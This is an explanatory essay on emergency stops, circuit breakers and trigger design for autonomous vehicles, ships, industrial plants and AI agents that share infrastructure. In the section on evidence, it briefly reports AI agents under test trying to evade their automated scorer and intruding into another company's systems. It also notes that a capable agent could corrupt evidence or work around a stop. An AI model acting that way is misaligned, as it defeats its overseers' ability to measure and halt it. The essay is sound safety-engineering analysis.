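# Emergency stops and circuit breakers for autonomous systems that use shared infrastructure

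## What an emergency stop protects and what it consists of

Emergency stops and circuit breakers halt or limit an automated system when its activity becomes dangerous. The red button on a factory machine protects the person beside it. Other stops protect people further away who need the same road, market or port as the automated system.

In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dead signals or in the middle of intersections. Fortune (2025) reported that other cars had to swerve around them. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis sent so many requests for human confirmation at once that some answers came late, and the delays added to the congestion.

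A shared resource is something of limited capacity that many parties use and no single user owns, such as a street, market, port, computer network or emergency call line. Collateral harm is harm that a system's activity does to other users of such a resource, rather than to the system's own owner or customers. When a robotaxi stalls, for example, the driver stuck behind it suffers collateral harm, but the passenger doesn't, because the passenger is a customer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the worse possibility of hundreds of stalled robotaxis getting in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

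An agent here is an automated system, such as a vehicle, a trading program or AI software, that chooses and carries out actions with little human involvement. Its operator is the organization that runs it, alone or as part of a fleet, and can send it commands.

### Why operators stop too late

Take a port gate that can handle 100 trucks an hour. The simplest model in queueing theory gives the average time a truck spends there, waiting and service together, as

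$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where μ is the service rate and λ the arrival rate. At 80 arrivals an hour the difference is 20, so a truck spends a twentieth of an hour at the gate, or 3 minutes. At 95 arrivals it spends 12 minutes, and at 99 it spends 60. The step from 80 to 95 costs each truck nine minutes, and the four trucks after that cost each of them another forty-eight. At 100 arrivals or more the queue never settles to an average at all.

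Agents can do the same damage by reducing capacity. If a stalled truck blocks part of the gate and the service rate drops from 100 to 85 an hour, 80 arrivals an hour are enough to produce the 12-minute average. A taxi stopped in an intersection reduces a street's capacity in a similar way.

The formula assumes that trucks arrive at random and independently of one another, that service times follow an exponential distribution, that there is one server, and that the arrival and service rates hold steady long enough for the queue to settle. Real gates are different. *A Data-driven and multi-agent decision support system for time slot management* (2023), a study of the Port of Rotterdam, models a terminal gate with several servers and an arrival rate that changes over the day. Timetables also shorten waits considerably. For a simulated container port whose berths are about 94% full, *From Annual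 Throughput to Vessel Schedules* (2026) puts the average wait at 3.80 hours if ships arrive at random and 1.72 hours if they keep roughly to schedule. So the 60 minutes is not a forecast for an actual gate, and a single busy hour at 99 arrivals would not produce it, because a queue takes time to build. The formula is useful for showing the shape of the curve, which is nearly flat over most of its range and very steep near capacity.

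The same formula also shows who pays. The arrival rate times the average time gives the total truck-hours spent at the gate in each hour, and the slope of that total is the cost of one more truck, μ/(μ − λ)². At 95 arrivals an hour this comes to four hours. The extra truck itself spends only 12 minutes at the gate, and the other 3 hours 48 minutes fall on the trucks around it. Suppose one company sends 20 of the 95 trucks. Adding another would cost its own fleet about an hour and everybody else's about three. A company that looks only at its own hour will go on sending trucks well after the port as a whole would want it to hold back. (A company with the gate to itself would bear all four hours and would have no such problem.)

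Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, calculated how far individual and collective interests diverge in this one-server queue. Each arriving customer sees the length of the line and either joins or leaves. Service brings a fixed reward, and each unit of time in the queue has a fixed cost. When the reward equals the cost of waiting for ten average service times and arrivals equal capacity, self-interested customers keep joining until ten are present. Their combined gain is greatest when joining stops at four, where Naor's formula gives a gain nearly 50% larger than at ten. The best limit falls as arrivals increase, from five at half of capacity to two at double capacity, while the self-interested limit stays at ten.

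Naor called some of his assumptions gross simplifications but argued that the qualitative result does not depend on them. *On the inefficiency of ride-sourcing services towards urban congestion* (2020) reports a similar result for city traffic. In its ride-hailing model, a larger fleet shortens the wait for the service's passengers but raises congestion for all private modes of transport.

Naor's paper describes two remedies, a cap on the length of the queue and a toll that makes joining less attractive. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a toll of this sort for AI agents that write to a shared database. An agent that submits text 95% redundant with what the database already holds would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. The cap is closer to an emergency stop, because it turns people away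 at a threshold no matter what they would pay. Naor also found that a toll collector who maximises its own revenue sets the toll too high and turns too many customers away, and whoever controls an emergency stop may have the wrong incentives as well.

### The five parts of a stop

Every stopping mechanism has five parts. The trigger is the condition or evidence that sets the mechanism off. The decision is the step at which a person or a rule turns that evidence into an order, and the action is what the order does to the machine. The scope is whether the order covers one machine, one operator, one area or everyone. The reset condition is what must be true before the stopped system may run again. The port gate, where automated trucks from several companies now arrive alongside human drivers, can serve as an example.

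**Trigger.** The port measures the average time at the gate and sets a threshold of 12 minutes. Any threshold allows two errors. A needless stop halts traffic when there is no serious harm, perhaps because one driver with the wrong papers held up the line for a while. A missed stop is a failure to halt traffic when there is serious harm. Lowering the threshold to 5 minutes would reduce missed stops but increase needless ones. If the port publishes the threshold, dispatchers who see the average reach 11 minutes may rush their trucks forward to get in before the gate closes. This is the magnet effect, in which activity speeds up towards a known stopping threshold because participants expect the halt.

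Either software or a duty manager can decide to close the gate. Software can close it within seconds of a reading. A duty manager is slower, but can notice that a broken scanner is causing the delay and send for a technician.

**Action.** A bare order to halt would be about the worst choice here, because trucks would stop in the gate lanes and on the approach road. The order has to bring each truck to a safe state, in which the halted system poses an acceptably low risk to itself and others. A truck already at the gate should finish and clear the lane, one on the road should go to a truck park, and one still at its depot should stay there. The corresponding term for self-driving vehicles is minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped condition that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving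 automation. Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the concept. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower level of automation than a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition.

The **scope** of a stop should depend on the cause of the problem. If a fault in one company's software sends every truck twice, the port only needs to hold that company's trucks. If demand is high, the order should cover every company, because a company that held back alone would lose its place to its rivals. This requires an authority that every company must obey, which may not exist. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this difficulty for AI agents from several organisations, where each organisation governs its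 own agents and none has authority over the whole system. A halt can also spread further than intended. In a correlated stop, many systems halt at once because they share a trigger, a supplier or a point of failure. For example, if five competing companies rented the same dispatch software and it crashed, all their trucks would stop.

**Reset condition.** Suppose the port holds all new trucks for an hour and then reopens as soon as the queue has gone. About 95 held trucks arrive together with the next hour's 95, at a gate that can handle 100. Even if the port releases the held trucks gradually, the gate can clear only five extra trucks an hour, so the backlog lasts 19 hours unless demand falls. The port therefore needs a reset condition stricter than "the queue is gone" and a limit on how fast the held trucks return. Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in *The Law of Stop*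 and found none that gives a complete account of when operation may resume.

### Emergency stop, circuit breaker, kill switch, throttle, geofence

People use these names loosely. The five parts help to separate them.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Decision | Action | Scope | Reset condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone sees a danger | Usually a person | Overrides the machine's other functions and halts it | One machine or a linked group | A person resets it deliberately |
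| Circuit breaker | A measured quantity crosses a set threshold | Automatic | Interrupts activity | Anything from one product or line to a whole market | A set time or condition |
| Kill switch | Evidence that one participant is doing harm | A person or a rule outside that participant | Cuts the participant off, for example by cancelling its orders or revoking its access | One participant or system | Whoever cut the access restores it |
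| Throttle | Activity exceeds a set rate | Usually automatic | Reduces the rate without halting | One agent up to everyone | Load falls |
| Geofence | An incident or closure at a place | Whoever draws the boundary on the map | Directs vehicles to leave the area or not to enter it | The vehicles that receive the boundary | Someone lifts the boundary |

"Circuit breaker" describes how an emergency stop's trigger and decision work, "throttle" describes its action, and "kill switch" and "geofence" mostly describe its scope. One mechanism can therefore have two names. For example, an exchange that automatically cancels a firm's orders once the firm's losses pass a limit is using a kill switch that works as a circuit breaker.

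A throttle would be the wrong choice for a truck that is about to hit someone, but it looks like the best choice at the port gate. Holding back four of the 99 trucks an hour cuts the average time from 60 minutes to 12 and leaves a far smaller backlog than closing the gate for an hour.

*Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), the international standard on emergency stops, requires that a single human action start the stop. The stop must override all other functions of the machine without impairing protective ones, such as the release of trapped people. It must stay in force until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself start the machine. The stop must also be designed so that a person deciding whether to press the button does not need to consider the effects of pressing it.

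That last requirement makes sense in a factory, where the designer has considered the effects beforehand and can divide the machinery into sections, each with its own button, if stopping all of it at once would create new hazards. It is much harder to meet on a road or in a market, where the effects reach strangers and change from hour to hour. A taxi that stops suddenly at the kerb at 3 a.m. is harmless, but one that stops in front of a fire station could block fire engines. Somebody has to weigh the effects on other users, either in advance or when the stop is ordered. ISO exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and a vehicle in the wrong place could well be one of them.

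Circuit breakers for AI software are at an earlier stage. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind sketch one for a market in which AI agents trade services. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource. The action is tiered, from higher transaction costs and rate limits on particular fast-moving agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. Full operation resumes once the anomaly has been analysed, classified and, if necessary, contained. The sketch outlines all five parts but gives no threshold values, which determine how often such a breaker would fire needlessly or too late.

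Perez sorts stops into four kinds, roughly from easiest to hardest. An escalator is the easiest because the hazard is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. A process plant needs trained operators to shut it down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process controls. On a railway, halting one train affects the trains around it, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate. Perez regards the plant and the railway as difficult in different ways and does not rank one above the other. AI agents are the hardest, since different companies control the models, tools and cloud services involved, and a capable agent may act to get around the stop.

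Even a device as simple as an escalator's stop button can go unused in an emergency or be pressed needlessly. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had long worried that pranksters would press its escalator buttons and make riders fall, so it avoided publicising them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

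## Bringing a single machine to a safe halt

In a factory, the emergency stop is a last resort. ISO (2015) says it should complement other protective measures, so a factory cannot leave a blade uncovered and rely on somebody reaching the button. The button must work at all times and override the machine's other functions in every operating mode. It must still leave protective functions working, and IDEC, which makes these switches, includes putting out fires among them.

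How the machine comes to rest is a separate matter. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes power immediately. It suits a small conveyor belt, because friction stops the belt almost as soon as the motor loses power.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. A large centrifuge would spin on for minutes if the power simply went, so the motor first brakes the drum.
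- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and keeps the power on. A robot arm can pause this way while its motors hold up a heavy part.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could move again. A driverless car that halts with its motor and computer running is in much the same condition as the paused robot arm, since it can drive off by itself.

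### Shutting down a chemical plant

Suppose a reactor mixes two chemicals that give off heat as they react, and a pump circulates cooling water around the vessel. Cutting all the power stops the feed, but it also stops the cooling pump while the chemicals already inside go on reacting. As they get hotter they react faster, and they may burst the vessel or release toxic gas. It is safer to close the feed, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, release the pressure, and only then switch off the pumps. US workplace-safety law allows for this kind of shutdown. As Perez points out, a court order closing a dangerous operation cannot bar the workers needed to shut the plant down in a safe and orderly way.

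When an alarm sounds, operators usually get the first chance to act. If they do not act in time, a safety instrumented system takes over. This is a set of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves that brings the plant to a defined safe state when a measured condition crosses a threshold. If the reactor's temperature rose above the limit, the logic unit would close the feed valve and fully open the cooling valve. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if the system fails.

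Engineers usually arrange the feed and cooling valves so that losing the control signal, for example through a cut cable, has the same effect as an order to shut down. Compressed air holds the feed valve open against a spring. If the air supply or its electrical control signal fails, the spring closes the valve. The cooling valve's spring works the opposite way and opens it.

This arrangement causes needless stops, about one a year in a plant with 50 such circuits that each lose their signal once in 50 years. Perez describes it as dominant industry practice but not a requirement of IEC 61511, the standard for these systems. Some equipment instead needs a signal to act. A fire-suppression system that floods a room with carbon dioxide typically works this way, because releasing the gas over a broken wire could kill the people inside.

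The shutdown system runs on software, so attackers can target it too. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, they found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Loss of signal is a good reason to stop a reactor partly because a reactor stays where it is and, once it has cooled down, obstructs nobody. A car that stops whenever it loses contact with its operator could block a street, and a whole fleet could lose contact at once.

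### A stop button that nobody pressed

A safety instrumented system can act without anybody noticing the danger, but an escalator's stop button works only if someone notices and presses it. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past a man trapped in an escalator at Davis station in February 2026 before someone called 911 after roughly 18 minutes. Perez adds that two people pulled at him briefly and then moved on, so at least some passers-by could see that he needed help but did not use the button.

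Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, then ran a campaign reminding riders to press the stop buttons. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advised passengers to look for the buttons at the top and bottom of an escalator as they approach it. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH (2026) reported that the person ahead of her pressed the button and that she had a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February.

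The campaign may have made the difference, but two cases can't establish that. The man fell shortly before five in the morning, while the woman had another rider just in front of her. People also have reason to hesitate before using the emergency stop, because it acts at once and can itself make riders fall. For ordinary halts, some escalators have a "glide stop" that brings the steps gently to rest within 60 inches.

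Trained people also fail to stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and try again if their approach to the runway is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project in which pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches. These pilots had a clear rule, a means of following it and a strong personal interest in doing so. Aviation has since turned to automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

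Going around is also an unusual kind of stop, because the aircraft keeps flying. It cannot stop in mid-air, so the pilot ends the dangerous manoeuvre by climbing away. A standstill is not always safe for a car either, though this is easy to overlook because cars can park almost anywhere.

### Where a driverless car should stop

The minimal risk condition in SAE J3016 is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. At level 4 and above, where no human has to be ready to take over, the car must be able to reach that condition by itself. The standard does not specify where the car must stop, so it may stop in its path, move out of the active lane or return to a depot, depending on the fault and the surroundings.

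Stopping in the lane requires the fewest working parts. A car with brakes and a rough idea of its lane can do it even if most of its sensors have failed. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, provides for such a stop, with hazard lights on and braking that should normally not exceed 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 9 seconds and 160 metres.

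Once the car has stopped in its lane, another vehicle may run into it, and the drivers behind have to wait or squeeze past. Suppose a street has two lanes in one direction, each able to carry 1,800 vehicles an hour, and 2,400 vehicles an hour arrive. With one lane blocked, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the queue takes another 10 minutes to clear once the lane reopens. The delay to other drivers totals 50 hours. If the car had left the lane after one minute, the total would have been less than 8 minutes, because in this simple model the total delay grows with the square of the time the lane stays blocked.

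Pulling over avoids most of that delay but is harder, because the car must detect what is beside it, perhaps cross a cycle lane, and find a gap at the kerb. Driving on to a car park or depot leaves the street clear but keeps a faulty vehicle among other people for longer. The right choice depends largely on what has failed. A car with a broken door sensor can probably drive to its depot if the door is shut, but one that cannot detect what is on its right should not try to reach the right-hand kerb.

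A car also has to identify correctly what has just happened to it. A pull-over manoeuvre in San Francisco went badly wrong because the car failed to do so.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her. It stopped, then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

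Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the technical causes. Their findings, which Cruise published in January 2024, show that the car moved a second time because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, although the woman had gone down in front of the car. The software was programmed to leave the traffic lane after that kind of side impact, so the car drove on. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not keep tracking them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

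The manoeuvre was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, and it would have been reasonable after many minor collisions. Here the safe choice was to stay at the first stop, but nothing kept the car there. A factory machine stays off after an emergency stop until a person resets it, whereas the Cruise car could start moving again on its own, and did so because its software misread the crash. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. A car that has only clipped a wing mirror may then block a lane until somebody comes to look at it, but that seems acceptable whenever the software cannot rule out that someone is under the car.

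California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October 2023. It declared the cars unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. According to the department, the video that Cruise first showed its officials ended at the initial stop, before the dragging. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless service across the United States.

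Quinn Emanuel's account was more favourable to the company. It found that Cruise staff had played or tried to play the full video for regulators, that connection problems had probably interrupted it, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging to the officials. The firm blamed poor leadership and judgement and found no plan to deceive. Cruise paid for the investigation, so the engineering findings, which count against the company and match the fault described in its recall, are more convincing than the findings on candour. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

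### Drones and ships

A category 0 stop would make a drone in flight fall, so drones that lose contact with their pilots usually hover, fly back to their starting point or land. The European Union's product rules for drones, in Delegated Regulation 2019/945, require most of the common classes to have a predictable way of either recovering the link or ending the flight in a way that reduces the effect on third parties in the air or on the ground. The right choice again depends on the surroundings. A drone that flies straight home could cross the approach to a runway, and one that lands where it is could come down on a motorway.

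The same regulation sometimes puts the safety of bystanders ahead of the aircraft. Pilots of class C5 drones, which may fly over controlled ground in populated areas, must have a separate control that forces the drone down and prevents it from travelling sideways under power. The descent may well break the drone, but it comes down within the controlled ground, which makes the people outside safer.

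Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aeroplanes whose pilot is incapacitated, chooses an airport, lands, brakes to a halt on the runway and shuts down the engine. It automatically radios other pilots and air traffic control to warn them that the aircraft is coming. The passengers are then as safe as the system can make them, but nobody else can use the runway until a crew has moved the aircraft.

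Ships are harder to halt. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets a general limit of 15 ship lengths for the distance a ship may cover in a full-astern stopping test, which is 4.5 kilometres for a ship 300 metres long. A ship without power cannot brake. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* blacked out while leaving Baltimore, drifted into the Francis Scott Key Bridge and brought it down, killing six road workers. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that a loose wire had caused an electrical breaker to open, which led to the loss of propulsion and steering. A loose wire in the reactor would instead close the feed valve.

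IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships in May 2026. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), separates three levels of trouble:

- If one system leaves the conditions for which its designers approved it, but the ship as a whole can still operate within its limits, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue.
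- If the ship as a whole leaves those limits, it should enter a predefined fallback state. The designers should set out in advance how it enters that state and how it recovers, and testers should be able to try both.
- If the ship goes beyond its fallback state, contingency plans take over.

Under the code, a fallback state can also be continued operation at a reduced level instead of a standstill, and a ship may need several independent fallback states at any moment. A human master remains responsible throughout and should have the means to intervene. The ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it changes to a fallback state.

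According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments can try out the rules, but the code itself does not require shipowners to follow them.

As written, the IMO code takes more account of outsiders than J3016 does. A driverless car can satisfy SAE's definition by stopping where a crash is unlikely, even if a fire engine cannot get past. A ship's fallback response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, and the designers should show that the response does not increase the threat to any of them. But the code's provisions on fallback states do not mention obstruction. A ship anchored across the only deep channel into a port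 closes the port, even though the ship may be in no danger and threaten nobody.

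## Choosing the conditions that trigger a stop

Whatever its threshold, a trigger can only catch harms that affect what it measures. If a ship anchors across a port's channel, its engine, steering and position could all read normal, and a trigger that monitored only that ship would never fire. A count of the ships waiting outside the port would soon reveal the problem.

### Three kinds of evidence

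**The agent's own behaviour** is usually the quickest evidence to collect. An operator can count errors, retries and requests for help within a second or so, and knows which machine they came from. But an agent can do harm without registering any error, as the Cruise car did when it pulled over. Operators also benefit from favourable readings. Perez cites Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. He points out that people devised that scheme, whereas a capable AI agent could corrupt the evidence against it without human help. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them.

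**The state of the shared resource** includes queue length, delay and, on a power grid, the frequency of the current, which falls when demand exceeds supply. These readings can also detect harm caused by many small contributions together. Suppose five companies each send 16 trucks an hour to a port gate that can handle 100 an hour. If one company increases to 20, the average time at the gate rises from 3 minutes to 3.75. If all five do, arrivals reach 100 an hour and the queue never settles at a steady length. Each company has added only four trucks an hour, which its own monitoring would probably not flag.

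The same thing happens on the internet. *Network Transport Circuit Breakers* (Fairhurst, 2017) points out that programs that slow down when they detect congestion can still cause it together, because many short transfers finish before the programs detect any.

A reading taken at the resource often does not show who is responsible. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped the OpenAI agents' intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Averages can also hide a local problem. The mean time at the gate may look fine while one truck blocks the lane that fire engines use.

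**Reports from people affected** can reveal the blocked fire lane even if no sensor covers it, but only if somebody notices the harm, knows whom to tell and thinks it worth reporting. At Davis station the first call for help came only after about twenty minutes. Reports are even less likely to reveal small harms. A delay of 30 seconds to each of 1,000 drivers adds up to more than eight hours, but hardly any of them would report it. Perez finds a similar weakness in the law. Courts and agencies can stop a system once the harm is visible, but they are much worse at stopping small harms before they add up, or disasters that happen too fast for anyone to build a case.

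### How sure to be before stopping

All three kinds of evidence leave some doubt, so a port or an operator has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let *p* be the probability that serious harm is under way, C the cost of a needless stop and L the loss that a needed stop avoids. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C, and carrying on has an expected cost of *p*L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

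$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) gives the same rule for doctors, where C is the harm of treating a healthy patient and L is the harm of leaving a sick one untreated.

If C is 1, the threshold is 10% when L is 9 and 1% when L is 99. If C and L are equal, it is 50%. L has to be a net figure. If a stop prevents 10 units of damage but causes 1 unit itself, whether or not it was needed, L is 9. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* warns that a careless table of costs can be economically incoherent, and setting L to 10 while also counting the stop's damage separately would be that sort of mistake.

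The probability threshold for stopping also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a missed stop causes nine times the loss of a needless one, and the operator bears all the loss from a needless stop but only a ninth of the loss from a missed one, because the rest falls on other users. An operator that counts only its own losses would set the threshold at 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, when the right threshold for everyone together is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. It would therefore ignore a great deal of evidence that ought to stop its machines. An operator may also stop its machines too readily, since a taxi halted in front of a fire station may harm other people far more than it harms the operator.

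Suppose next that harm is present in 1 of every 1,000 one-minute windows, and that a detector catches 99% of the harmful windows and gives a false alarm in 1% of the harmless ones. Of 100,000 windows, 100 contain harm, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives false alarms in 999 of the 99,900 harmless windows. So 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, or about 9%, which is just below the threshold. Stopping at every alarm would avoid 891 units of loss but add 999, so the port would do better to ignore the detector.

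Even an accurate trigger can cause mostly false stops, because harmless time windows vastly outnumber harmful ones. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small computer network with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, a detector that caught every break-in could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be right.

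Axelsson worried mainly about the person answering the alarms. He assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most half of them being false, and research on power stations, paper mills and large ships led him to think even that was generous. Nobody had yet run such an experiment on intrusion detection. His limit conflicts with the cost rule. With a bar of 10%, it makes sense to stop even when four alarms in five are false, but a duty manager who had seen that many false alarms would probably ignore the next one. That is a good reason to automate stops that are reversible and cause little disruption. More disruptive stops have a higher bar, so the alarms that clear it are more often right and a person is more likely to take them seriously.

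Even the 9% alarm is informative, since the probability of harm was only 0.1% before it sounded. Doctors often face this situation, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives them two probability thresholds. Below the lower one they leave the patient alone, above the upper one they treat, and in between they order a test. In the port's case, the test is a second detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a similar middle course in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

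### Combining detectors

If a second detector has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, both fire in 98 of the 100 harmful windows and in only 10 of the 99,900 harmless ones. When both fire, the alarm is right about 91% of the time. If the first fires and the second does not, the probability of harm goes back to 0.1%. Requiring both to fire misses one more stop in every 100 harmful windows than relying on the first detector alone.

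Independence matters a great deal here. If each detector errs with probability *e* and their errors have correlation ρ, then

$$P(\text{both err}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

which follows from the definition of error correlation in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems more reliable by having several agents vote. With *e* at 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the number of false double alarms from 10 to about 109, and an alarm is then right 47% of the time. At 0.5 it is right 16% of the time. At 1 the second detector adds nothing, and the figure is back to 9%. The pair clears the 10% bar until the correlation reaches about 0.9, so even a badly correlated pair can justify a stop at these costs, but with far more needless stops than the independent calculation promises.

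*The Six Sigma Agent* is much more optimistic, but its own formula contradicts its claim that eleven agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still reach its target of 3.4 errors per million. At that correlation, the formula gives the group an error rate of almost 5%, more than ten thousand times the target, because eleven agents that nearly always err together are hardly better than one.

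High correlation is a realistic worry when the detectors are AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. Using the two best models may therefore provide less independence than expected. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cautiously recommends treating models from one family as highly correlated, up to a correlation of 1, unless there is better evidence. A detector that counts an agent's retries and one that measures the queue are more likely to fail for different reasons, although a holiday rush could set off both.

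Process plant engineers have long combined sensors by voting. They describe an arrangement by the number of devices that must vote for a shutdown and the number installed, as Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains. The table applies the common arrangements to the example above, assuming independent errors, C = 1 and L = 9.

| Votes needed | Harmful windows missed, of 100 | Needless stops in 100,000 windows | Share of stops that are right | Net saving |
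|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 999 | 9% | −108 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01 | 1,988 | 5% | −1,088 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 10 | 91% | 872 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03 | 30 | 77% | 870 |

Two-out-of-three voting limits both missed harms and needless stops. It misses about three times as many harms as one-out-of-two and causes about three times as many needless stops as two-out-of-two. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* gives the same ratios for plant equipment. At these values of L and C, two-out-of-three performs almost the same as two-out-of-two. It does better once L is more than about ten times C, ignoring the price of the third detector.

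The safety consultancy exida notes in *Frequently Asked Question* that when two devices must agree to trigger a stop, common causes of failure increase needless stops but reduce missed ones. This is because devices that tend to fail together also tend to give the same signal. The effect is reversed when either device alone can trigger a stop.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) points out that a majority vote may miss a hazard that only one specialised module can detect. Making the modules independent does not fix this. In the case of the five companies, if a port had polled one monitor of truck behaviour, one of the queue and one of public complaints, the other two would have outvoted the queue monitor, which was right. It is safer to vote among detectors that measure the same thing and to let each kind of evidence trigger a stop separately. The paper also describes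 waiting for a quorum as the conservative choice, which is true before starting a risky action but not before a stop, because the machine keeps running during the wait.

### How long a decision can take

Collecting a second reading takes time, and the harm goes on meanwhile. If harm accumulates at a steady rate *h*, the total before the halt is

$$H = h \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{rest}})$$

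where the four times are those needed to detect the problem, decide what to do, transmit the order and bring the machine to rest. With a limit on acceptable harm, the time left for the decision is that limit divided by *h*, minus the other three times.

Suppose 110 trucks an hour arrive at the port gate and the queue grows by 10 an hour. If the approach road has room for 20 waiting trucks, the queue will reach the public road in two hours. If the port needs 15 minutes to confirm the trend and 5 to notify the companies, and trucks already on their way keep arriving for another 30, the duty manager has 70 minutes left, which is enough time to telephone a technician or find out whether a broken scanner is to blame.

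Suppose a faulty software agent sends 1,000 excess requests a second to a shared database that can absorb 10,000 before other users lose service. The stop must take effect within 10 seconds. If detection takes 5 seconds, transmission takes 1 and the agent needs 1 to finish what it has started, 3 seconds remain for the decision. Nobody can read an alert, understand it and choose a response in that time, so software has to order the stop, and a person can review it afterwards.

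The formula assumes a steady rate, so it underestimates harm that speeds up. In the blocked-lane example, the total delay to drivers grew with the square of the time the lane stayed closed, so doubling the response time would quadruple the harm. In such cases, an operator should use the accumulated total instead of multiplying the response time by the rate in the first minute.

Requiring more evidence before a stop makes detection slower. If a detector uses 10-second windows, waiting for three alarms in a row instead of one adds 20 seconds. If false alarms in different windows were independent, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 would fall to 1 in a million, but the same broken sensor could easily cause all three alarms.

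### A full specification: RFC 8084

Fairhurst's *Network Transport Circuit Breakers* (RFC 8084) sets out all of these choices for one shared resource. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in 2017 as a best current practice. Most internet traffic uses congestion control to slow down by itself when a network is congested. The breaker is a last resort against traffic that doesn't slow down and so leaves too little capacity for other users.

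The breaker has a meter at each end of a network path. One counts the packets that enter in each measurement period and the other counts those that leave, and the breaker uses the two counts to calculate the share lost. The period may last from seconds to tens of seconds, but it must be longer than congestion control needs to react. Fairhurst prefers a threshold expressed as a ratio, such as 10% loss, and the breaker should trip only if the loss exceeds it several times, for example in three successive measurements. With these values, if 10,000 packets enter a path every 10 seconds and 8,800 come out, the loss is 12% and the breaker trips after 30 seconds.

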